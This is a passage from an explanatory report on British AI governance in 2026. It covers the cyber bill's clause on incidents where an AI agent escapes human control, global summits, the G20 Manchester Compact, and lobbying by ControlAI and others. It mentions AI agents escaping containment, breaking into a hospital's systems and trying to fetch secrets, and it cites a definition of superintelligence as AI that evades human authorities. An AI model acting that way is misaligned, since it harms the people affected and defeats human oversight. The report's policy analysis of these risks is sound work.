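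That reply deals with turning off all AI. It is less convincing against an order to shut down one model in one British data centre, which would go modestly beyond the orders ministers could already give under the bill. An executive at a data company objected more convincingly in TechRadar that an emergency switch would not have prevented the summer's breaches, which came from misconfigured test environments and poor monitoring. A switch can shorten an incident, but only after somebody has noticed it. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported the further criticism that British firms would still depend too much on foreign technology.

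Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor who sits with no party, wanted to establish AISI in law and give it its own powers. Lord Birt thought the bill was too narrow because it covers only 12 sectors of national infrastructure. He proposed an Office for Cyber Resilience, a single regulator that could recommend adding sectors as threats changed. According to Mondaq, Holmes supported Birt and referred to the single AI regulator in his own bill. The government rejected a single regulator.

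Ministers proposed 64 amendments of their own. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that one group concerned orders in circumstances "involving a risk to national security interests". Holmes said others would set up a regime for high-risk vendors and could force companies to get security clearance from the Cabinet Office before signing technology contracts. He was uneasy about how much power this gave ministers. Such a regime might later be used to keep an unsafe AI supplier out of essential services, though ministers had not presented it as an AI measure.

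### The October speech and the new clause

Narayan spoke on 12 October, after an AI agent had breached a public health body in Australia. He called a similar attack on Britain "likely, if not inevitable", according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He planned to build on two pilot schemes that had already used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems. He told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. On the law, he said the government was looking at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Collins (2026) summarised his aim as doing more about unauthorised activity by AI agents, in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*.

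Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Incident reporting was only under consideration, she said, and might apply only to the victims of incidents, the operators of essential services, and not to AI companies.

A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled its clause. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives the official purpose as understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats. The same package allows information to be shared abroad only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

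The power lets the government gather information only after a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent has caused an incident, as Miller explains in *Cyber security*. He objects that the clause doesn't require anyone to report near misses, although they are the best early warning. Miller is the technology chief of a company that sells AI security, so he gains if businesses worry about their agents, but his objection is sound. At his own company, defences stopped an agent that tried to fetch secrets from live systems, and under the bill the government might never hear of such a case.

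In UnHerd, Smith read the clause far more broadly than the government described it. She argued that ministers could make developers run their own tests and penalise those that refused, as well as inspect and test worldwide. She also argued that the bill could cover the developer of a model used by an energy company as a critical supplier, along with the developer of an open-weight model that the company had built on.

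The two descriptions are partly compatible, because a power that applies only in narrow circumstances can still be intrusive when used. An inspector investigating why an agent escaped will need to see how the developer tested it, which may mean visiting a laboratory in San Francisco.

Smith's argument about critical suppliers is stronger for closed models than for open ones. A developer that sells a hospital or power company access to its model is plainly supplying a service, but a regulator would struggle to call a developer a supplier if it only publishes its weights and may not know who uses them. In either case, using a model would not bring its developer under the bill unless the regulator designated that developer.

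She also warned about drawbacks, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. Smith attributes the British delays to regulatory friction, but Britain had no general AI law, so the 7% figure is weak evidence about what a power to investigate incidents would do.

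Her complaint about scrutiny was justified. The clause arrived at the last stage for substantial amendments, and she expected only one day of debate on it, Monday 26 October. The government will set much of the detail in secondary legislation after consulting the industry. Peers had already objected to this practice elsewhere in the bill. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be moved in Grand Committee* includes an amendment from Clement-Jones to remove a power that would let ministers rewrite the Act's rules on consultation and parliamentary scrutiny of a code of practice.

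The Lords added the clause, and by late November the bill was back in the Commons. Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her. At the start of December the bill had not become law, and the government was still promising to amend it.

Polo had spoken before the government tabled the clause, which addresses part of her criticism. It would give ministers a new power that could apply to developers. But there was still no timetable for the secondary legislation, and developers would have no general duty to report.

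### If a foreign company's agent disrupted a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent and it gets onto the internet. The agent breaks into the records system of an English hospital that has never dealt with the company, and locks the staff out for two days.

| | Present law | Cyber bill | AI bill that MPs want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | Developer may cooperate with AISI voluntarily | The same | Developer must support its safety claims with evidence and admit independent evaluators |
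| The hospital | Reports within 72 hours | Gives notice within 24 hours, reports within 72 | The same as under the cyber bill |
| The developer | No duty to report to ministers | Must answer if ministers use the new clause | Must report the incident, and near misses too |
| Stopping the agent | Ministers ask the company | Ministers can order the hospital to isolate its network | A regulator can suspend the system or halt the testing |

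Under present law, the health regulator could inspect the hospital and demand information from it, but could not do either to the developer. The data protection regulator could investigate if the agent had exposed patients' records. The police could investigate computer misuse, but that offence requires a person who knew the access was unauthorised, and in this case nobody may have intended any access. Ministers could make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, a power that no government used even during the covid pandemic. These might help the hospital but would have little force in California.

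The cyber bill would mainly give the government more information. The government would hear of the attack sooner and could require the developer to explain what had happened. Ministers could sanction the company if it refused, but most frontier companies would probably answer because they want British customers.

If the hospital had bought the agent from its developer, a regulator might have designated the developer as a critical supplier. Ministers can give orders to organisations that a regulator supervises, so they might then be able to order the developer itself to limit what its agent does. That possibility supports Smith's wider reading, at least for companies with contracts in essential services.

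The clause might not be triggered if criminals had sent the agent on purpose, even if the damage to the hospital were the same, because an agent that follows a hacker's instructions has not escaped control. On the published facts, the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions could count as either a loss of control or a deliberate use of an agent.

Only the AI bill that Liam Byrne's business committee proposed would have placed duties on the developer before its agent escaped. The bill might not have prevented the escape, since an evaluator can miss a fault too. But it would have given British ministers some legal power over how the company contained the agent, if they could enforce it abroad.

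### Should AISI become a regulator?

Parliament could change AISI's status in several ways, which people often conflate when debating the issue. An Act could simply establish the institute in law, so that a prime minister could no longer abolish it when reorganising departments. The Act could also give AISI a right to examine models. Making AISI a regulator would go further, because it would then set standards and punish companies that broke them.

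Kyle's plan of November 2024 was to make AISI independent of ministers and testing compulsory. Tarassenko's amendments would have gone further, with new clauses on AISI's "standards, inspection and enforcement powers", and he cited the Hugging Face attack in support. Byrne's committee also wants enforcement, but by a separate body. The government has done none of this, and it moved AISI into the Cabinet Office, which brought the institute closer to ministers than Kyle had intended.

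Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5.1 strengthened the case for a legal right of access. Such a right would have helped if the company was merely reluctant, but it would have helped less against the White House's request later that month. If Washington had turned that request into an order, a company would have had to break either British or American law, and American companies would probably have obeyed their own government.

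AISI could have the power to demand evidence from companies about AI incidents, while another body handled penalties. This could address the worry that companies would tell AISI less if it could punish them. Air accident investigators already work this way, in that they can compel airlines and manufacturers to hand over evidence but do not fine anyone or assign blame, because their job is to prevent future crashes.

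The October clause comes close to this arrangement without specifying who will carry out the inspections. Ministers will need experts who can read an agent's records and tell whether its developer could have prevented an escape, and most of those in government work at AISI. If they carry out the inspections, the institute will take part in compulsory investigations of companies whose voluntary cooperation it still needs for all its other work.

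## Britain's attempt to lead an international agreement

Even if the cyber bill lets British officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, they will need help from American or Chinese authorities when a company refuses to let them in. British ministers have therefore spent three years trying to get other governments to agree on what AI developers should do. They have obtained several declarations, but none legally binds developers.

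### Why ministers take the problem abroad

According to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), most frontier developers are outside British jurisdiction, and in July 2026 it was unclear whether Britain would get access to their best systems, or on what terms. An agreement between governments could apply to those companies even though a British Act could not, as long as their own governments enforced it.

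Hosting a summit also gives a country influence, because the host chooses the subject, invites the guests and usually writes the first draft of whatever they sign. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argued in the Associated Press's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* that Britain can bring AI companies together partly because it pioneered the technology but is not competing with the United States and China to lead it. AISI also adds to Britain's influence, because it convened more than 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report, with advisers nominated by over 30 governments, and because other countries want to learn from its tests.

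A summit is also easier for a prime minister than a law. Ministers can sign a declaration without a vote in Parliament, but they must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. A declaration costs companies nothing until somebody turns it into rules, so few people have a reason to oppose it. No minister has given this as a motive, but it is consistent with their actions. Sunak hosted the Bletchley summit while declining to legislate, and Burnham has put the G20 ahead of an AI bill.

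### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | What the participants agreed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU recognised the risk of catastrophic harm and agreed to study it together | The joint scientific report and further summits went ahead, but some developers withheld models from testing |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and governments promised to work on common risk thresholds | The leading American developers published frameworks, but governments had no common thresholds by the Paris summit |
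| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States refused | The declaration contained no duties that a developer could breach |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including Britain, the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration, mainly on access to AI and its benefits | Switzerland agreed to host the next summit in 2027 |

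China signed the Bletchley declaration, which placed no specific duties on Chinese companies. The promise to let governments test models before release came in a separate agreement between a group of companies and a smaller group of governments that did not include China. China's signature is therefore weak evidence that it would accept outside checks on its developers.

Britain hosted the Seoul summit jointly with South Korea. Companies there went further than any government had by promising to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. But each company set its own level, and the MPs who questioned four developers in October 2026 found that this was still the case. A company could therefore keep its Seoul promise while accepting more risk than the public would.

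In Paris, Starmer's government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. This was a fair description of the text, but the American vice-president, JD Vance, had also warned foreign governments at the summit against "tightening screws" on American technology companies, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. Critch and Luke, in *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, linked Britain's rejection of the declaration to the government's search for economic growth. Both explanations could be true, since ministers may have disliked the text and also seen an advantage in siding with Washington.

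By the New Delhi summit, the main subject had moved from the dangers of AI to its uses. This made agreement easier, and both countries that had refused to sign the Paris declaration signed the one in New Delhi.

### American pressure

Britain wants American investment and access to American models, and the Trump administration has shown it can withhold cooperation on technology. In September 2025 the two countries signed a Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. American companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside it. Three months later the United States suspended the deal in a dispute over British trade barriers that had little to do with AI.

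The administration has also used the G20 to oppose international rules. The G20, which consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, decides by consensus. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* pointed out that a country with most of the leading developers has less to gain from international oversight than one with none.

On 2 September 2026, under the American presidency, every G20 member, including Britain, endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). In it, ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" and to rely on existing rules where possible. They said any new regulation should concern "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". In a separate statement, G20 ministers affirmed that consumers would decide, through free-market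 competition, which AI models best met their needs.

The published principles stop short of a call to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, although *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, described them that way. A government could argue that loss of control is a novel problem that existing law does not cover, and the ministers also supported international technical standards. Burnham therefore has some room to pursue his plan without contradicting what Britain signed.

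But Britain's signing of the Carolina Principles weakens its explanation for refusing the Paris declaration. The Principles contain even less about national security or the governance of frontier AI, and a Labour government signed them without any public objection. The quality of the text was therefore probably not Britain's only reason for refusing in Paris.

Business leaders at the meeting supported the American position. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, told officials to regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. That test would allow rules on AI-assisted hacking, which already happens, but it would exclude most measures against a loss of control until one had occurred, when they might be useless.

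### Burnham's plan for the G20

Burnham announced on 22 September that AI would be central to Britain's G20 presidency. In his first speech to the United Nations General Assembly, he called for "a single set of global principles and standards" (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). Hours earlier, Trump had told the same assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

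Burnham had tried to prevent a quarrel by telling reporters on the eve of the speech that he did not want to be a "doom-monger" and would assure Trump that Britain's approach was measured (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He argued that good relations with the European Union, the United States and China made Britain an "honest broker". He also announced an AI partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure (ABC Color, 2026, *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"*). Other governments may doubt that Britain can broker between the United States and China while it depends on the United States for its AI models and much of its security. The White House reinforced that doubt the same month by asking companies to delay AISI's access to new models.

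Liz Kendall, the last technology secretary, told Politico that before Burnham took office, ministers had discussed making AI central to the G20 presidency, according to enikos.gr.

On 30 November Burnham named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact and gave it four "guardrails", which the Prime Minister's Office published:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
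- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI benefits the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Incident reporting would be the easiest of these to turn into a rule. Governments could agree on what counts as an incident and how soon a developer must report it, and several already have similar rules for cyberattacks. Independent checks would be harder because governments would have to agree on who the experts are. American officials may insist on their own experts, and Chinese officials are unlikely to accept American or British ones.

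Human control is the most important guardrail but the least ready to become a rule. A government can order a company to keep a system under control, but existing safety methods are too limited for any tester to certify yet that the company has succeeded. An enforceable rule would probably require developers to stop or slow down when they cannot show they have control, which Burnham has not proposed.

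Keeping AI away from "bad actors" could also conflict with publishing a model's weights, and the four guardrails do not settle whether such releases should continue.

### Standards first, a formal agreement later

Politico's sources said Britain planned to seek agreement first on technical standards, which the AI companies could largely police themselves. A formal global agreement on regulation might come later, but the United States, China or both would probably resist it.

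A technical standard is an agreed written method for doing or measuring something. A standard for frontier AI could specify how testers should check whether a model can copy itself, which tools to give the model, and what to publish. Two countries that test the same model with different supporting software could disagree about whether it is dangerous. Common methods would make their results comparable. AISI was due to publish details of new standards, for discussion, before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December.

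Kendall announced in April that Britain would use a July meeting of AI security institutes to publish best practice on evaluating models, and would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In June AI companies asked the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, to share some oversight with them through common standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that the G7 accept, provided that governments and civil society helped write the standards and somebody could enforce them.

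Brookings' condition is sensible, because the Seoul commitments showed the problem with letting companies judge whether they have kept their own promises. Standards would still be useful without enforcement, since a later law or treaty could refer to them and save years of drafting. But governments might treat the standards as the agreement itself and never begin the second stage.

Even the first stage may be slow. Andrew Strait, who led AISI's work on societal resilience until August, told Politico that fully formed standards would take years to develop.

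### A deadline that Burnham called too late

The G20 leaders' summit will take place in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026). Burnham told MPs that waiting until then to agree safeguards would be too late. At the pace ministers have quoted, AI's cyber abilities could double three times in the year before the summit.

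Burnham's model for the agreement is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups drew up principles that each country then put into effect. Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, hosted its leaders in London in April 2009. They endorsed tougher capital rules for banks 19 months later, and banks had until 2019 to meet them in full. Burnham has allowed about 14 months between his UN speech and the Manchester summit.

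The comparison does show that G20 members can coordinate national rules without a treaty. But in 2009 they had all just suffered from the financial crisis, and most already had bank regulators that could impose the rules. Only a few members have frontier AI developers, and neither the American nor the Chinese government wants a foreign body supervising its developers.

Britain was unlikely to make much progress in Miami. Trump was due to host the G20 leaders there on 14 and 15 December and had not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank, according to Reuters reporting in myportal.gr's *Δεν προσκαλούν τους επικεφαλής του ΔΝΤ και της Παγκόσμιας Τράπεζας στη G20*. The American presidency had also cut 16 working groups to four tracks and put AI under innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. Politico's sources expected no separate session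 on technology and thought the war in Ukraine would dominate. British officials planned to bring up the guardrails in private while Burnham spoke about AI in public.

Officials known as "sherpas" will do most of the bargaining for their leaders. Jonathan Black, a former British sherpa, told Politico that the sherpas' first meeting, in December or January, and another in March usually settle the outline of what the leaders will try to agree. Britain therefore has until about March 2027 to persuade the other members to put the compact on the agenda. An official told Reuters that Britain's other priorities could include public debt, private investment and reform of the development banks.

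On 4 December the Miami summit was still ten days away. Trump told reporters that day that China would be represented in some form.

### Supporters and critics

Several AI companies support international standards, but they want different things from them. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic endorsed Burnham's warning and had already proposed, in a November essay, laws requiring risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, as well as measures to manage the pace of frontier development. The measures to manage pace go beyond Burnham's guardrails.

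But Amodei also wants tighter controls on technology exports to China. In June he and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. An alliance of democracies that restricts China's access to chips would make China less likely to sign a global agreement.

King Charles has helped to bring the companies together. On 4 December executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch of the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace. Two of the ten principles are that humans must always control AI, and that developers and the organisations using their systems should share responsibility for foreseeable harm. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the principles were not designed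 to shape future regulation, so attending committed the companies to very little.

Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer who chairs the all-party group on AI, told a conference that the four guardrails needed a great deal more work. An anonymous Labour MP told Politico that the British approach was chaotic and that officials in Beijing and Washington had no idea what Britain wanted. Both criticisms were fair in early December, because Burnham had not said which guardrails would become duties, who would check that companies met them or what would happen to a company that did not.

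### What American and Chinese consent would require

American officials would probably want any agreement to be voluntary, to leave enforcement to each country and to rely on standards that industry helps to write, because they obtained all three in the Carolina Principles. They would also want Chinese developers to face the same demands as American ones. A formal treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president could abandon it.

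China would want an equal part in writing the standards. It has a rival project, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to establish in Shanghai in July, according to Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). China joined the G20 consensus on technology in September but agreed to only part of the finance ministers' statement, because it objected to passages on trade imbalances and debt, as MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports. So China will sign a general text on AI but is likely to oppose one that singles out its companies.

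Each side would also need a way to check whether the other was complying. Testing a released model shows what it can do, but not whether its developer is already using a better one internally to build the next. Inspectors could look for that inside companies and data centres, but they might also see commercial and military secrets. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton suggests that Britain specialise in this problem. A reliable method that did not reveal secrets could do more for an agreement than another declaration, because neither country has much reason to hold back its own developers if it cannot check on the other's.

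Burnham told The Economist in November that bringing the two powers together "feels challenging", Hornung reports in *Burnham: Putin not invited to next year's G20 in Manchester*. If they refuse, Britain could try what one of Politico's sources called a coalition of the willing. India might join, since its prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global AI compact at the 2025 G20 in Johannesburg, Bhaumik reports in *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI*. The leaders there also adopted, without the United States, a declaration covering AI, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

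A coalition without the United States and China could not directly supervise most frontier development. But its members could require companies to report incidents and accept independent tests as a condition of selling in their markets. A developer would find it much harder to give up those combined markets than Britain's alone. The members would risk American retaliation, and Britain would have a lot to lose because it depends on American models and investment.

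## Who presses politicians on AI, and how

Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis about the dangers of AI two days before he announced his four guardrails. The Prime Minister's Office said he would speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI within days. Most people who want to change British AI policy cannot speak to the Prime Minister, so they start by emailing an MP.

### What each group can offer

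| Group | Whom it mostly approaches | What it offers | What it can threaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Ministers and officials | Investment, access to models, expertise | To invest or launch products elsewhere |
| Campaign groups | MPs and peers | Briefings, draft amendments, publicity | Bad publicity, letters from constituents |
| Think tanks | Officials, advisers, committees | Research and ready-made proposals | Public criticism |
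| Creative industries | Peers, ministers, the press | Jobs, famous supporters | Hostile coverage, lawsuits |
| Constituents | Their own MP | Votes | To vote for somebody else |

Information is valuable in Parliament because MPs typically have only three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems. Some peers have no staff. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, estimated that 80–85% of the politicians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Several told her that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits.

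Academics also compete for politicians' time. At Evidence Week 2026, researchers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative briefed MPs and peers on how Britain could secure access to frontier AI. They had spent months cutting their message to under five minutes, but Wymes (2026) recalled in *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* that few of the conversations followed the script.

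Members of the public can petition Parliament. The government responds to petitions with 10,000 signatures, and Parliament may debate those with 100,000. A petition on superintelligence had 63 signatures at one point before its closing date of 20 September 2026, according to UK Parliament.

### How ControlAI arranges a briefing

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, which it believes could cause human extinction. Andrea Miotti founded and runs it. Its backers include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

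*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, gives the fullest figures on the campaign. It declares a conflict of interest, as its writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and it recommends giving ControlAI more money. It puts ControlAI's staff at 9 to 15 in 2025 and early 2026, of whom about three worked on British politicians.

Leticia García Martínez leads that work. She began by looking for politicians with an interest in AI, but this was slow, so she started emailing widely. When she got no reply, she wrote again, and some politicians later thanked her for persisting. Briefings lasted about 45 minutes, and two people from ControlAI usually attended.

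Politicians had no reason to believe a stranger's claim that AI could cause extinction, so García Martínez first showed them the 2023 statement in which scientists and company heads called reducing that risk a global priority. She let them read the signatories' names, which include Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Then she explained that developers do not fully understand how their models work, and compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must prove that their products are safe. She brought press cuttings and a poll to show that voters cared. At the end she asked each politician to support ControlAI's statement and to suggest a colleague she could meet.

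Some politicians trusted the companies more than she did. One told her that if a company was developing a system with unacceptable risks, its board would stop it. She would answer such points with a question, and in this case she asked whether boards always prevent harm.

### Who has signed, and what they signed

Supporters of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* want Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems. They agree that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for the world to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

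Parliamentary staff warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but some politicians did. Supporters only have to agree that experts have given the warning, and the statement does not mention a ban. Labour MPs who signed it were asking the government to carry out their party's manifesto.

By mid-May 2025, about a third of the roughly 70 politicians García Martínez had met supported the campaign. CARE's *Parliamentarians call for AI regulation* (2025) reported that the number of supporters passed 100 in December. On 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 supporters, of whom 93 sat in Parliament, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

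ControlAI's website names 44 MPs and 44 peers without giving their parties. Sorted by the party each MP stood for in 2024, the Commons names divide like this:

| Party | MPs named as supporters | MPs elected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 9 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 |
| Green | 4 | 4 |
| Conservative | 3 | 121 |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 |
| SDLP | 1 | 2 |
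| Alliance | 1 | 1 |
| Reform UK | 0 | 5 |

The campaign is cross-party, as it claims, but its support in the Commons comes mainly from Labour and the smallest parties. Only four of the MPs on its list are Conservatives or Liberal Democrats, though both parties have several peers on it.

The campaign held more than 160 meetings to get its 125 signatures. According to lgonza, nearly half of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. That accounts for only about 80 signatures, so many politicians must have signed without a briefing, for example by email. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that the first ten supporters were the hardest to get, and that the next 30 or 40 came steadily as she held more briefings. After that, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and MPs found it easier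 to sign once people they trusted had done so.

British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent politicians over 10,000 emails, which by ControlAI's own estimate produced five to ten signatures. Meetings were far more productive, but politicians who accept one are probably more open to the argument than those who don't, so ControlAI could not expect to persuade half of Parliament just by meeting everyone.

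The campaign's supporters call it one of the fastest in recent British politics because it gathered 125 signatures in 16 months. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, and counted from then, the signatures took 20 months. That is still quick for such an unfamiliar subject. Zero Hour, a small climate campaign, took about five and a half years to get 192 MPs and 54 peers to support its bill.

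But the Friends of the Earth campaign that led to a climate change law had much broader support. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and the group then got 412 MPs to sign a motion for the law. The government introduced a bill within 18 months of the campaign's launch. Signing a motion commits an MP to very little, so the number of voters who wrote in may have impressed ministers more than the number of MPs who signed.

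### What a signature leads to

In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Miotti (2026) credits the group's campaign with two debates in the House of Lords. Lord Hunt, one of ControlAI's supporters, opened the January debate on superintelligent AI.

Alex Sobel has done the most. In March 2026 he proposed a "last-resort powers" amendment to the cyber security bill, which ControlAI helped him draft and 11 MPs co-sponsored. The bill left the Commons without the amendment, which could have been the first law anywhere to define superintelligence, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

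According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), ControlAI drafted the bill to ban superintelligence that Sobel introduced in September. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can evade or overpower the human authorities. A developer might not know whether a system met that definition until it had built it, so the bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to such a system.

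More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Burnham on 11 September to support the bill (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They also wanted him to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The group was smaller than the 93 at Westminster who had supported the statement by May, perhaps because a ban is a bigger commitment than regulation. The government said the bill was not the right approach. The bill was due its second reading on 13 November, but Mondaq thought it unlikely to progress much further without government support.

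Supporters also want different things. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Baroness Berger, who has led the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed (2026) that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, and serious investment in Britain's own AI. A minister could provide the investment without restricting any developer.

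It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without ControlAI's campaign. Lord Clement-Jones chaired the Lords committee that reported on AI in 2018, and Baroness Kidron had campaigned on technology for years. Both support ControlAI, but not everything they have done since they signed can be credited to the campaign. García Martínez herself names two outside causes of MPs' growing interest, the spread of sexual deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development. The summer's hacking incidents came later and probably raised that interest more than either.

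There is even less reason to think the campaign changed Burnham's mind. ControlAI had briefed Number 10 by February 2026, when Starmer was still Prime Minister. Burnham attributed his principles to talks with companies, AISI and other leaders, and those principles do not include a ban. ControlAI may have made the subject easier to raise, but the published evidence isn't enough to tell how much.

### How companies reach ministers

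ControlAI has concentrated on backbench MPs and peers, while AI companies deal directly with ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 recorded meetings about AI between ministers and the industry and its supporters from October 2024 to December 2025. The technology department held 314 of these, about five a week. It met Google or Google DeepMind 37 times and all non-industry groups combined 28 times. ControlAI had about one recorded meeting with a minister and none at the technology department.

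Twelve AI organisations also hired outside lobbying firms. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon used three each. The public lobbying register covers only outside firms, not companies' own lobbyists, and nobody publishes a full record of MPs' meetings.

These figures come from supporters of ControlAI, though they drew them from official disclosures. The figures measure access, and a technology minister would be negligent not to meet technology companies. But a minister who hears from companies every day will know their objections to a proposed rule in detail, and may know much less about the case for it.

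Companies can also offer ministers things that a campaign group can't, such as the investment of about £31 billion that came with the 2025 technology deal. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have signed memoranda with the government. These are not legally binding, but they make ministers partners of companies they may later have to regulate.

People also move between government and AI companies. Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic, and Matt Clifford took a lobbying job there. George Osborne, a former Chancellor, joined OpenAI. They bring their new employers contacts and an understanding of how ministers make decisions. AISI has gained from people moving the other way.

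### Three think tanks

Think tanks write much of the detailed policy that ministers and committees later argue about. Their funding and interests can differ widely, as three examples show.

Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, founded the Tony Blair Institute. Much of its money has come from the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, which sells computing power to AI companies. The institute set out its main proposals for the promised AI bill in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), written with people from industry, universities and civil society. The paper proposed binding duties only for well-funded developers, with expert bodies setting the technical details, and said AISI should not become a regulator. It also called for more money for existing regulators, which had received £10 million to prepare for AI, while AISI had been allocated £400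 million up to the end of the decade.

The paper advised the government not to rush, partly on the grounds that frontier models then posed limited security risks. That assessment was reasonable in September 2024, but AISI's later cyber tests have made it out of date.

The Ada Lovelace Institute studies how AI affects people and society, and gets most of its funding from the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust. In 2024 it argued that public bodies should be able to demand access to models and block unsafe releases. In line with that position, it criticised Narayan's October 2026 announcement for placing no new obligations on developers.

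The Centre for Long-Term Resilience works on extreme risks, including AI and engineered pandemics. It depends on philanthropists who share that concern, including Tallinn. In 2024 it proposed that the government set up a system for reporting AI incidents. The clause that ministers added to the cyber bill two years later covers part of that proposal, though the summer's incidents are a more likely reason for its timing than any policy paper.

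A donor's interests can help explain which subjects a think tank chooses to study, but they don't show that its proposals are wrong. A reader should check whether those proposals would disadvantage its donors.

### Does talk of danger serve the large companies?

Critics of AI safety campaigns argue that strict rules would protect the richest companies from competition. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, including independent assessments. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* pointed out that a company with billions of dollars can afford expensive testing more easily than a small rival can.

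Supporters of regulation reply that the rules can apply only to the most capable systems, so that small companies are exempt. OpenAI itself proposed this. Supporters also argue that without rules, large companies decide for themselves what is safe, which gives them more power than they would have under a regulator.

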